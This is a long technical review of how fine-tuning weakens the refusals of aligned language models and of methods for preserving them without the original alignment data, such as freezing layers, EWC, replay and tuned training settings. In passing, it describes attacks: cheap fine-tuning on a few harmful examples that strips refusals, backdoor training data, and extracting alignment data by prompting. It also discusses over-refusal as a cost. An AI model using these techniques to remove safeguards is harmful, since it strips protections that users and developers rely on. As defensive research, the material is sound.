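# Preserving a model's prior values during fine-tuning when the original data is unavailable

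## What can be lost in fine-tuning, and what does it mean to lack the original data?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller dataset, usually to fit it to one job, such as answering insurance questions or writing code in a company's house style. Developers mostly start from a chat model that someone else has already aligned, that is, trained to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and act on a set of stated values. They have the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, but they usually lack the alignment data, meaning the examples, preferences or feedback used to train that behaviour. Training on new material can make the model lose some of what it learned before, and the standard way to prevent this is to mix in some of the old data, which these developers usually don't have.

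Researchers have proposed five main ways to preserve a model's earlier behaviour without the original data. A developer can freeze some of the weights so that training cannot change them. KL anchoring adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to individual weights, with larger penalties for weights that mattered more to the earlier behaviour. Generated replay mixes examples written by the original model into the training data. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added weights. These methods differ in how much information they need, and much of that difference is unclear from the label "data-free", which is common in this literature.

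### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model gains many of its abilities before it learns to refuse requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training, in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text and other content. By learning to predict each next token (a word or part of a word), the model picks up grammar, facts and considerable skill at coding and mathematics. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not consistently answer questions or decline them.

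The model learns its habits in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show it prompts paired with good answers, some of which are refusals. Many then add preference training, where each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model writes its own answers and is trained towards those with higher reward scores. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes this stage from the earlier ones because the model no longer has fixed targets to imitate.

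Post-training is a small part of building a model, and safety examples are a small part of post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose larger version took about 56 days to build, with about 47 spent on the base model and 9 on post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning. CoCoNot, one safety dataset in the mixture, contributes 10,957 of them, or about half of one percent.

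A developer who then fine-tunes the finished model repeats the supervised step with new examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the original model's weights and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. Each of the m examples has a system prompt s (standing instructions to the model), a user message u and a target answer a. The sum shrinks as the model gives the target answers higher probability. No term measures whether the model still behaves as it did before, so if a change that helps with insurance questions also makes refusals less likely, the sum does not penalize the drop in refusals.

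Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities or behaviour through new training. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of refusals as a case of it, with safety alignment as the first task and the user's data as the second. The goal is to learn the second task while keeping the loss on the safety data constant. This loss measures how badly the model reproduces the intended safe answers. Without the safety data, a developer can neither train on the first task nor compute this loss. Each of the five methods therefore holds something else constant (weights, output probabilities, or answers to generated prompts) and relies on that to preserve safety.

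### The demonstration that harmless data can do harm

The usual yardstick for safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{Judge}(\text{answer to } x) = \text{unsafe}\right]$$

where H is the set of harmful requests and the judge is normally another language model. Lower is safer. The number depends on the test set and the judge, so an ASR from one paper does not compare directly with an ASR from another.

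Qi and colleagues showed early on that ordinary fine-tuning can raise the attack success rate (ASR). They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their "harmfulness rate" counts only answers with the top grade, so it is a strict form of ASR. They then fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass over public datasets of everyday instructions with no harmful intent. They used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, so it cannot account for the change.

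| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning Llama-2 on Alpaca raised the number of harmful answers from one to about 53 out of 330. Harmful answers were more common for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for others, and higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage. A deliberate attack does much more harm. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, for under $0.20, raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%.

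Qi and colleagues also tried the obvious repair, mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data. With 250, 500 and 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. All three rates were still well above the original 5.5%, and quadrupling the examples from 250 to 1,000 brought no further improvement. Qi and colleagues point out that the original model had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, while the repair used only imitation. This difference is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

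These are 2023 models, but the effect persists. Guo and colleagues report that, in their worst case, fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised an aligned model's attack success rate from near zero to 85.7%. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) trained Llama 3 on grade-school mathematics problems, and its rate of harmful answers on one set of adversarial requests rose from 10.5% to 22.9%. Researchers still disagree about why arithmetic training does this. Proposed explanations include conflicting training signals and damage to a narrow pathway that turns recognition of harm into refusal.

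A model that refuses every request gets a perfect attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful ones ("how do I kill a Python process?"). *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) measures the share of such prompts that the model answers across three test sets (XSTest, Fortress and False-Reject) and plots that share against resistance to attack.

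### Why the data is missing

Developers mostly do not publish the original data. A company that releases an "open-weight" model gives out the finished weights and often little else. *OPEN-1B* (2026) places Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM in this group and contrasts them with OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia, whose makers also release the data and recipe. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases and found that none of the 27 open-weight entries disclosed enough for an outsider to replicate the data. Their audit covers only pre-training data, not alignment data, so it is indirect evidence here. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found training data among the most opaque topics. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although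 the indicators and the set of companies also changed.

Developers have a commercial reason to withhold alignment data in particular, since they usually regard it as "a significant competitive asset", according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025). Privacy is another reason, listed with access restrictions in the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026). Few developers release their data, which makes the exceptions valuable to researchers. Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage of Olmo 3, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) published its whole fine-tuning mixture as a single dataset.

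Even a developer willing to share its data might have no complete dataset to give. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle risky requests. During reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer to a safety-related prompt. One reward model scores the answer's safety s between 0 and 1, a second scores its helpfulness h, and the reward is the product h × s. An unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. The model keeps changing as it generates these answers. An outsider who obtained "the data" from this stage would get prompts without reference answers, plus a written policy and the scoring models that applied it. A log of the sampled answers would include the bad ones.

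Alignment data can also take forms other than prompts and refusals. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on documents about the values it wants them to have and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, in addition to conversations and reinforcement learning. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe those intended values publicly in *Claude's Constitution*. Readers can learn from such a document what the training aimed for, but it does not replace the training data, and a collection of refusals would cover only a small part of that data.

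Even when the original dataset is unavailable, some of the alignment data survives in the model's weights in a form that a developer can sample. Barbero and colleagues prompted open models with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the models produced text very close to their own post-training examples, including the same mathematics problem with a few numbers changed.

### Five levels of access

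What a method requires sorts the field better than what its inventors call it.

| Level | What the method uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The original weights and the new task data, nothing more | A penalty on changes in the model's outputs, computed on the new task's own prompts |
| (b) | Text that the original model generates | Generated replay |
| (c) | A summary that the original developer computed from the alignment data and saved | Fisher values for EWC |
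| (d) | Public examples that stand in for the missing ones | Open datasets of harmful requests and refusals |
| (e) | The original alignment data | Ordinary replay, useful here only as a benchmark |

Only level (a) is strictly data-free, but authors use the term for almost anything above the last row. *From Weights to Features* (2026) applies it to a method that stores no examples from earlier tasks, and compares that method with EWC on that basis. In robotics, *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) applies it to a system that regenerates its old training material from the earlier task instructions. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) uses the clearer phrase "substitute or self-generated" samples instead.

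The difference matters most for EWC. Its penalty uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in each weight. Computing it for the old task requires running old-task examples through the model. Alssum and colleagues could do this because their setting is a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and keeps its own safety dataset. An outsider with only the weights needs the company to have published the Fisher values. Otherwise, the outsider must estimate them on generated or public text, which puts the method at (b) or (d). Dark experience replay, the best method in Alssum and colleagues' comparison, is even harder for an outsider to use because it requires stored safety examples and the original model's raw scores for each possible next token.

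At level (b), generating text requires only the weights in principle, but Fang and colleagues also used a list of safety topics to steer the generation and a separate guardrail model to check the answers. Both bring in outside judgement about what counts as safe. They could run the level (e) comparison on only one of their four models, OLMo 2, because the others had no public training data. Claims that substitute data works as well as the original tend to rest on similarly limited evidence.

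### Keeping the behaviour or meeting a standard

"Preserving safety" can mean making the fine-tuned model behave as the original did, including its mistakes, or making it pass a fixed test, such as an attack success rate below 1%, regardless of the original's score. These goals coincide when the original model has a flawless record, but few models do.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) pursues the first aim. Its method trains the model to match the original's confidence on a small set of safety-related tokens and leaves the other tokens largely unconstrained. If the original gave harmful answers to 6% of test requests, a model that preserved its behaviour perfectly would also give harmful answers to 6%. Fang and colleagues move towards the second aim. When the original model answers one of its own generated requests unsafely, they rewrite the answer before training on it, and they observe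 that the resulting model can be safer than the original. One of their examples is a request for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel, which Llama 3 had agreed to write. A model that learns to decline such requests will have a lower ASR on this grading, but many novelists would consider that over-refusal.

If a method lowers the attack success rate (ASR) below the original model's, it has changed the model's behaviour in a direction the test rewards, so the drop is not evidence that the method preserves behaviour. This matters more for recent models. A model trained along the lines Yuan and colleagues describe often gives a partial, general answer where an older model would flatly refuse. Fine-tuning it on flat refusals may well keep its ASR low while removing its original way of handling such requests.

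A fair test of any method therefore needs to measure the same fine-tuned model's earlier safety (with over-refusal alongside ASR), its earlier capabilities, and its success on the new task. If any of these is left out, a bad method can look good. For example, a penalty strong enough to stop all learning preserves safety and earlier capabilities perfectly but fails on the new task. Fang and colleagues report safety and new-task accuracy together, which would expose that failure, but these two measurements are little help in judging whether, for instance, a model trained on mathematics can still answer medical questions. The fine-tuned models in Qi and colleagues' experiments remained competent at benign tasks, so a developer who checked only that would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

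## Why does harmless training data weaken refusals?

Researchers have four main explanations for why a model trained on everyday instructions or arithmetic starts to answer harmful requests. Updates that help with the new task may move the model's weights in directions that undo the safety training. Training may disrupt a small part of the network that makes the model refuse when it recognizes harm. Refusals may fade along with everything else the model learned earlier. Or the training settings may be too aggressive, and gentler training on the same data would leave refusals mostly intact. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they call for different remedies.

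### Conflict between new and old gradients

Training moves a model's weights in small steps. For each example, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the step goes the opposite way. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used a standard approximation to estimate how a step on one example affects another:

$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta),\ \nabla\ell(z';\theta)\rangle$$

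Here z is a harmless training example, z′ is a harmful request paired with a harmful answer, θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, and η is the learning rate. The left side is the drop in loss on the harmful pair, so the larger it is, the more probable the harmful answer has become. The right side is large when the gradients for z and z′ point the same way. A harmless example can therefore push the model towards harmful answers.

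He et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples and measured an average attack success rate of 13.0%. When they instead used 100 Alpaca examples chosen by their gradients, the rate was 66.5%. For Dolly, the rates were 8.2% with random examples and 53.3% with chosen ones. The chosen examples were often lists, bullet points or math questions.

The ranking worked only when He and colleagues subtracted each Alpaca example's similarity to the gradients of safe answers from its similarity to harmful gradients. The bottom 100 examples then produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.8%. When they ranked by similarity to harmful gradients alone, the 100 least similar examples produced an ASR of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% from the most similar.

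Guo and colleagues argue that conflict makes the damage worse but is not needed for it. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 76.2%. With 100 low-conflict examples, the ASR was still 52.7% when they chose the examples using a ranking based on He and colleagues' work, and 66.7% when they used a later method. In a version of the model with extra safety training, the later method's low-conflict examples led to a higher ASR than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%).

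This is weaker evidence against the conflict account than it looks. Guo and colleagues describe their first ranking as comparing examples only with harmful gradients, and He and colleagues had found that this form of comparison could not identify safe examples. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) also argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that updates which start without conflict can still curve into safety-sensitive directions, so a ranking made before training can go out of date.

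Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked at the size of each example's gradient instead of its direction. They trained models on 3,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples, choosing those with the largest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median size, or a random set. Qwen2.5 7B's attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest gradients, 12.7% with the random set and 5.8% with the near-median gradients. The order was the same for Llama 3.1 8B. The selection needs no safety examples, only gradients computed on the new task data, but it made training take about 1.5 times as long.

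Bach and colleagues suspect that examples with large gradients pull the model back towards its state before alignment. If so, their gradients should point more in that direction than smaller ones do, but the evidence for this is weak. In parts of the last layer, gradient size correlated modestly with similarity to the expected direction (0.18 to 0.41), and in the middle layers there was no correlation. For the main component of Llama's last layer, average similarity to that direction was 0.104 for large gradients and 0.102 for medium ones.

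A simpler explanation is that large gradients indicate a mismatch in format. The large-gradient examples had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, against 54.6 for the middling group, and many were classification or closed questions to which a chat model would normally give a longer reply. Training on such questions can also distort measurements of harm. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Some of these models then answered harmful requests with a single letter or word, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Bach and colleagues used the same classifier, so some of the harm they attribute to large gradients could be meaningless replies mislabelled as unsafe. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*,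 found instead that open-ended questions with longer answers did the most damage.

The choice of harmless examples affects how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. It is still unclear whether gradient conflict is the reason. A fair test would use He and colleagues' two-sided ranking on a recent model.

### A small pathway from recognition to refusal

Guo and colleagues propose that a model learns to recognize harmful content in pre-training, and that alignment mainly teaches it to refuse when it does. Fine-tuning would then weaken the link between recognition and refusal without removing the model's ability to recognize harm. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as released, and versions they had trained further on 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. The further-trained versions started with an attack success rate of 0% on the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues wrote.

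Their first evidence comes from Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity to weight changes that EWC also uses. The calculation separates the possible weight changes into directions, each with a sensitivity λ. Moving the weights a small distance α along one direction changes the outputs by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\alpha^2$$

where the change is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If a few directions have a very large λ, small movements along them can alter behaviour a great deal.

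For refusals, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity on average, against 27% for answers to science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 72% and 22%. Safety training then made refusals far less sensitive, lowering the largest λ about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, refusals' sensitivity kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output projection, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. The MLP is the block in each layer that processes every token separately, and its output projection is the matrix that writes the result back.

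The 11.2-fold rise in sensitivity may be partly a result of the weakening of refusals. Guo and colleagues computed sensitivity from the gradients of fixed refusal texts, and those gradients tend to grow when a model becomes less likely to produce the texts. The same effect would help explain why sensitivity fell during safety training. It does not explain the more useful finding, that the rise appeared only in the final layers.

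Guo and colleagues next looked at what the model computes while reading a harmful request. Each layer of a language model updates a list of numbers, and the model converts the final list into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies that conversion after each layer to show which token the model would favour if it stopped there. They defined the refusal margin as the difference between the scores of the top refusal token and the top compliance token. In the aligned model, the refusal score rose above the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through those layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

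The logit lens gives only observational evidence, so the researchers then tested cause and effect with activation patching. They ran the same harmful request through the aligned and fine-tuned models, copied the activations at a single layer from one model into the other, and let the computation continue. Copying the aligned model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. Copying in the other direction turned the aligned model's margin negative.

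The 96.9% figure does little to distinguish between explanations of the damage, because almost any of them would predict a figure near 100%. After the final layer, the model only rescales its activations and multiplies them by one matrix to get the token scores, so copying those activations nearly copies the answer itself. The patches at earlier layers are more informative. Their effects were smaller and increased with depth, which fits a fault in the late layers but also fits small changes that accumulate through the whole network.

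Zhang and colleagues provide separate evidence from a model's internal activations. They averaged the activations for answers that complied with harmful requests, subtracted the average for refusals, and treated the difference as a "compliance direction". After harmless fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B's activations on harmful requests had moved much further along this direction than along a similar direction for perceived harmfulness. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups inside the model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* concludes from the shape of the loss on harmful content that fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour without erasing it, which is consistent with these findings.

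If the recognition survives, restoring refusals should be easy, and Guo and colleagues found that it is. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. They also recovered some refusals without training by starting each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000.

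These recoveries do not prove that the original behaviour returned, because Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal after the repair. They checked capability with multiple-choice and yes/no benchmarks, which could easily miss over-refusal. Recovery after a forced "I'm sorry" does not prove it either, because those words make a refusal the natural continuation of almost any request. Giving the same ten examples to a model that had never learned to refuse would be a useful control. If that model learned just as quickly, the speed of recovery would be little evidence of what had survived.

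### Forgetting beyond refusals

If the pathway account is right, fine-tuning should weaken refusals much more than other abilities. Guo and colleagues' results for full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, only partly support this. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Released model | Measure | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 5,000 |
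|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASR | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ASR | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |

Qwen's results after fine-tuning on 100 examples fit the pathway account well, since the model lost most of its refusals but less than five points on MMLU. Llama lost almost 14 points after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it scored little better than guessing. Damage on that scale is ordinary catastrophic forgetting, even if something else also weakened the refusals. Models trained with low-rank adapters lost much less in the same study.

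In the Llama version with 256 safety examples, the 50 repair examples restored refusals after the 5,000-example run but raised MMLU only from 30.6% to 32.7%. A developer who checked only the attack success rate would have thought the model was fully repaired.

### Training settings that are too aggressive

Such a large loss of general knowledge from 5,000 everyday instructions suggests that the training itself was too aggressive. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, a batch size of 20 and five passes over the data. With 100 examples, that is only 25 updates, so each update had to be large to do so much damage.

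In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the reported safety loss. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with the settings Qi and colleagues had used, which gave an ASR of 16.0%. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several batches into one update. The best combination cut the ASR to 4.6% and raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, the ASR fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the MT-Bench score also fell slightly, from 4.98 to 4.67.

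Kim and colleagues also showed that refusals can break without any training data. As they added more random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared while MT-Bench scores fell only slowly. Random noise doesn't come from a gradient that could conflict with safety, so this result favours the view that refusals are fragile under any sufficiently large change to the weights.

They proposed a further method, which keeps a running average of the weights during training:

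$$\theta_{\text{avg},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\text{avg},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

In this formula, η is the share given to the previous average, not the learning rate. The method needs no safety data and cut the ASR on Dolly to 2.7%, with an MT-Bench score of 4.33. The result may well be real, but its cause is unclear, because the formula does not support Kim and colleagues' claim that the average retains safety knowledge from the original model. At their preferred η of 0.25, the original weights' share falls below one in a million after ten updates. If training instead continued from the averaged weights at each step, the rule would only make each step a quarter shorter.

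The gains also varied across models and tests. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests, while WildJailbreak disguises them in more elaborate prompts. The figures below are attack success rates after training on Dolly.

| Model | Test | Default settings | Tuned settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | WildJailbreak | 57.5% | 48.9% | 37.3% |
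| Qwen2.5 3B | AdvBench | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | WildJailbreak | 83.1% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3 3B | AdvBench | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3 3B | WildJailbreak | 80.0% | 65.7% | 49.4% |

Tuning helped every model on both tests, but Qwen and Phi still had an attack success rate above 13% even on direct requests. Kim and colleagues give no WildJailbreak scores for the original models, so readers cannot tell how much of the remaining weakness came from fine-tuning. Tuning also lowered all three models' scores on harmless WildJailbreak prompts, from 80.5% to 74.8% for Llama, which may indicate over-refusal. Kim and colleagues measured their main result, a drop from 16% to about 5%, by keyword matching, which counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "illegal" and "Hello!".

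The choice of data also matters when the training settings are held constant. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 15,000 examples from Orca, another instruction dataset, and measured an ASR of 0%, against 16.0% for a similar amount of Dolly. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports effects of both settings and data, from experiments that trained Qwen3 8B separately on groups of Dolly examples sorted by predicted risk. At a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵, the ASR was 13.9% even for the riskiest group, far lower than at higher rates, but riskier groups still weakened refusals more at every rate tested.

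The loss of safety may also depend on which training settings developers choose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models with low-rank adapters on tasks with checkable answers, and measured accuracy and safety over five passes through the data. Safety generally worsened in the first two passes and then improved. By the last pass, where accuracy was usually highest, both 8-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers about as often as before fine-tuning, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was less safe on average. These results are encouraging, although the adapters may partly explain them. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers usually run such experiments only once with fixed settings and have rarely explored the learning rate, so it is unclear how far much of the earlier literature's results depend on those settings.

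### What each explanation asks of a defence

If gradient conflict is the main reason refusals weaken, a defence has to find the directions that protect refusals and remove the examples or updates that oppose them. The ranking by He and colleagues requires harmful requests with both harmful and safe answers, which someone without the original data would have to take from public data. If Springer and colleagues are right, the defence must also keep checking for conflict during training. Filtering by gradient size needs no safety data, but it discards most of the new training examples, including some that the task may need.

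If the pathway account is right, protecting a small part of the network should be enough to preserve refusals. A developer could freeze or restrict the final layers' MLP output projections and train the rest, or repair the damage afterwards with a few safety examples. Guo and colleagues did not test freezing, which would check their account more directly than patching the final layer. If refusals still collapsed with those weights fixed, changes to other weights would also have to be contributing.

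A defence that targets only refusals can leave most of the forgetting in place. Llama's MMLU score stayed near chance even after its refusals returned. To prevent forgetting, a developer needs to keep the model's behaviour steady across many kinds of prompt, by penalising changes in its outputs or weights or by training on its earlier answers.

If the training settings weaken refusals, the easiest defence is a lower learning rate with more passes over the data. It should come first because it requires no information about the original training. Other methods should be compared with it, since a defence that beats ordinary fine-tuning at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ may only be undoing harm that these gentler settings could have avoided.

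## Can safety be kept by freezing the weights that carry it?

A developer can find the weights that matter most for safety, freeze them at their original values and train the rest. This is more selective than lowering the learning rate, which makes every weight move less. If the pathway account is right, freezing should protect refusals with little loss of performance on the new task. In tests, it has worked when the training data contained a handful of harmful examples and failed when the data contained more. Researchers also disagree about which weights to freeze.

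### Why a frozen layer can still behave differently

Once a developer has located the weights to protect, freezing them is simple. At each training step, the update to weight j becomes

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j\, g_j$$

where g is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and m is 0 for frozen weights and 1 for the others. A frozen weight ends training with exactly the value it had in the original model.

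What a layer computes, however, depends on its input as well as its weights. Each layer adds its result to the activations it receives:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell;\ \theta_\ell)$$

Suppose a developer freezes layers 6 to 12 of a 32-layer model. Training can still change layers 0 to 5. If it does, the same harmful request produces different activations at layer 6, and the frozen layers compute a different result from them.

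Training can also change layers 13 to 31, which add their own outputs after the frozen layers. Suppose the frozen layers contribute 3 points to the refusal margin (refusal score minus compliance score) and the later layers contribute 1. If training shifts the later contribution to −5, the margin becomes −2 and the model complies, even though the frozen layers still contribute 3 points.

A developer can prevent the first problem by freezing the input embeddings and every layer up to some depth. For the same text, the frozen part then produces exactly the same output as in the original model, but the layers above it can still override that output.

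### Finding the layers to freeze

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, proposed freezing the layers that carry safety during fine-tuning, a method they call SPPFT (safely partial-parameter fine-tuning). To find those layers, they run normal and malicious requests through the model and compare the activations at each layer using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The candidates are the layers where the activations for the two kinds of request start to diverge. To set the exact boundaries, they scale the candidate layers' weights and observe how over-refusal changes. According to the summary in *Surgery* (2026), the method selects layers 6–12 in Llama 3 8B and 6–14 in Llama 2 7B.

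Li, Yao and colleagues tested SPPFT with ordinary instruction data and with backdoor data, which contains nothing harmful but trains a model to change its behaviour when a trigger appears. Freezing the selected layers largely preserved refusals that full fine-tuning destroyed. This is the most relevant evidence for a developer whose fine-tuning data is harmless.

These methods need examples to locate the weights that carry safety. SPPFT uses 100 in its first stage and 731 in its second, according to *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026). Three other methods use between 128 and 2,000 examples to pick out single weights, rows and columns of weight matrices, or parts of a low-rank adapter. Public prompts can serve as the examples, so someone without the original data can use these methods, but the methods are not strictly data-free.

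Different methods also locate safety in different layers. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) scales the attention weights of one layer at a time and picks layer 13 in Llama 3, just outside SPPFT's range. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) identifies the layers where fine-tuning most disturbs the model's processing of harmful inputs, which are layers 20–26 in a 3-billion-parameter model and 15–19 in a 7-billion-parameter one. Guo and colleagues' evidence pointed to the final layers. In *SLDR* (2026), strengthening a layer can increase or reduce refusals, depending on the layer. Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things, but a developer still has to choose which layers to freeze.

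Li, Su and colleagues checked whether a single method gives a stable answer. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful prompts and computed the intersection over union (IoU), the number of components that all ten runs selected divided by the number that any run selected:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_{10}|}{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_{10}|}$$

A perfectly stable method would score 1. Most results fell between 0.28 and 0.72, and one method scored 0.01 on Mistral 7B. Attempts to reproduce SPPFT's published layers failed on all four models tried.

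The middling scores are better than they look, because a ten-way IoU is a strict measure. If ten selections shared 90% of their members and each had its own remaining 10%, the IoU would be only 0.47. But when Li, Su and colleagues removed the components that also mattered for harmless requests, the IoU of the row-and-column method on Llama 2 7B fell from 0.62 to 0.16, which is harder to attribute to the strictness of the measure. Most of the components the method had consistently found were therefore ones the model also uses for ordinary work.

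SPPFT may also be protecting the wrong ability. It looks for the layers where a model starts to tell malicious requests from normal ones, but fine-tuning seems to leave that ability mostly intact. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations could still identify harmful requests after fine-tuning, with a score of 0.98, while a second classifier, which predicted whether the model would refuse, collapsed. Recognizing harm doesn't depend much on alignment either. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained similar classifiers on three base models and their aligned versions. The classifiers ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 91–94% of the time in the base models and 95–98% in the aligned ones.

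### What happens with harmful training data

Lee and colleagues also ran the most demanding test of freezing so far, on six aligned models from four families. They first fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples, which removed its refusals. They then copied the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, to find the depth at which refusals began to return. Finally, they froze every layer up to about that depth and repeated the training.

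The table shows the ranges over three runs. Refusals are the share of harmful requests that the model explicitly and coherently declined, and unsafe answers are the share for which the classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged the model's answer.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusals, original | Refusals, frozen | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 |
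| Tulu 3 8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 |
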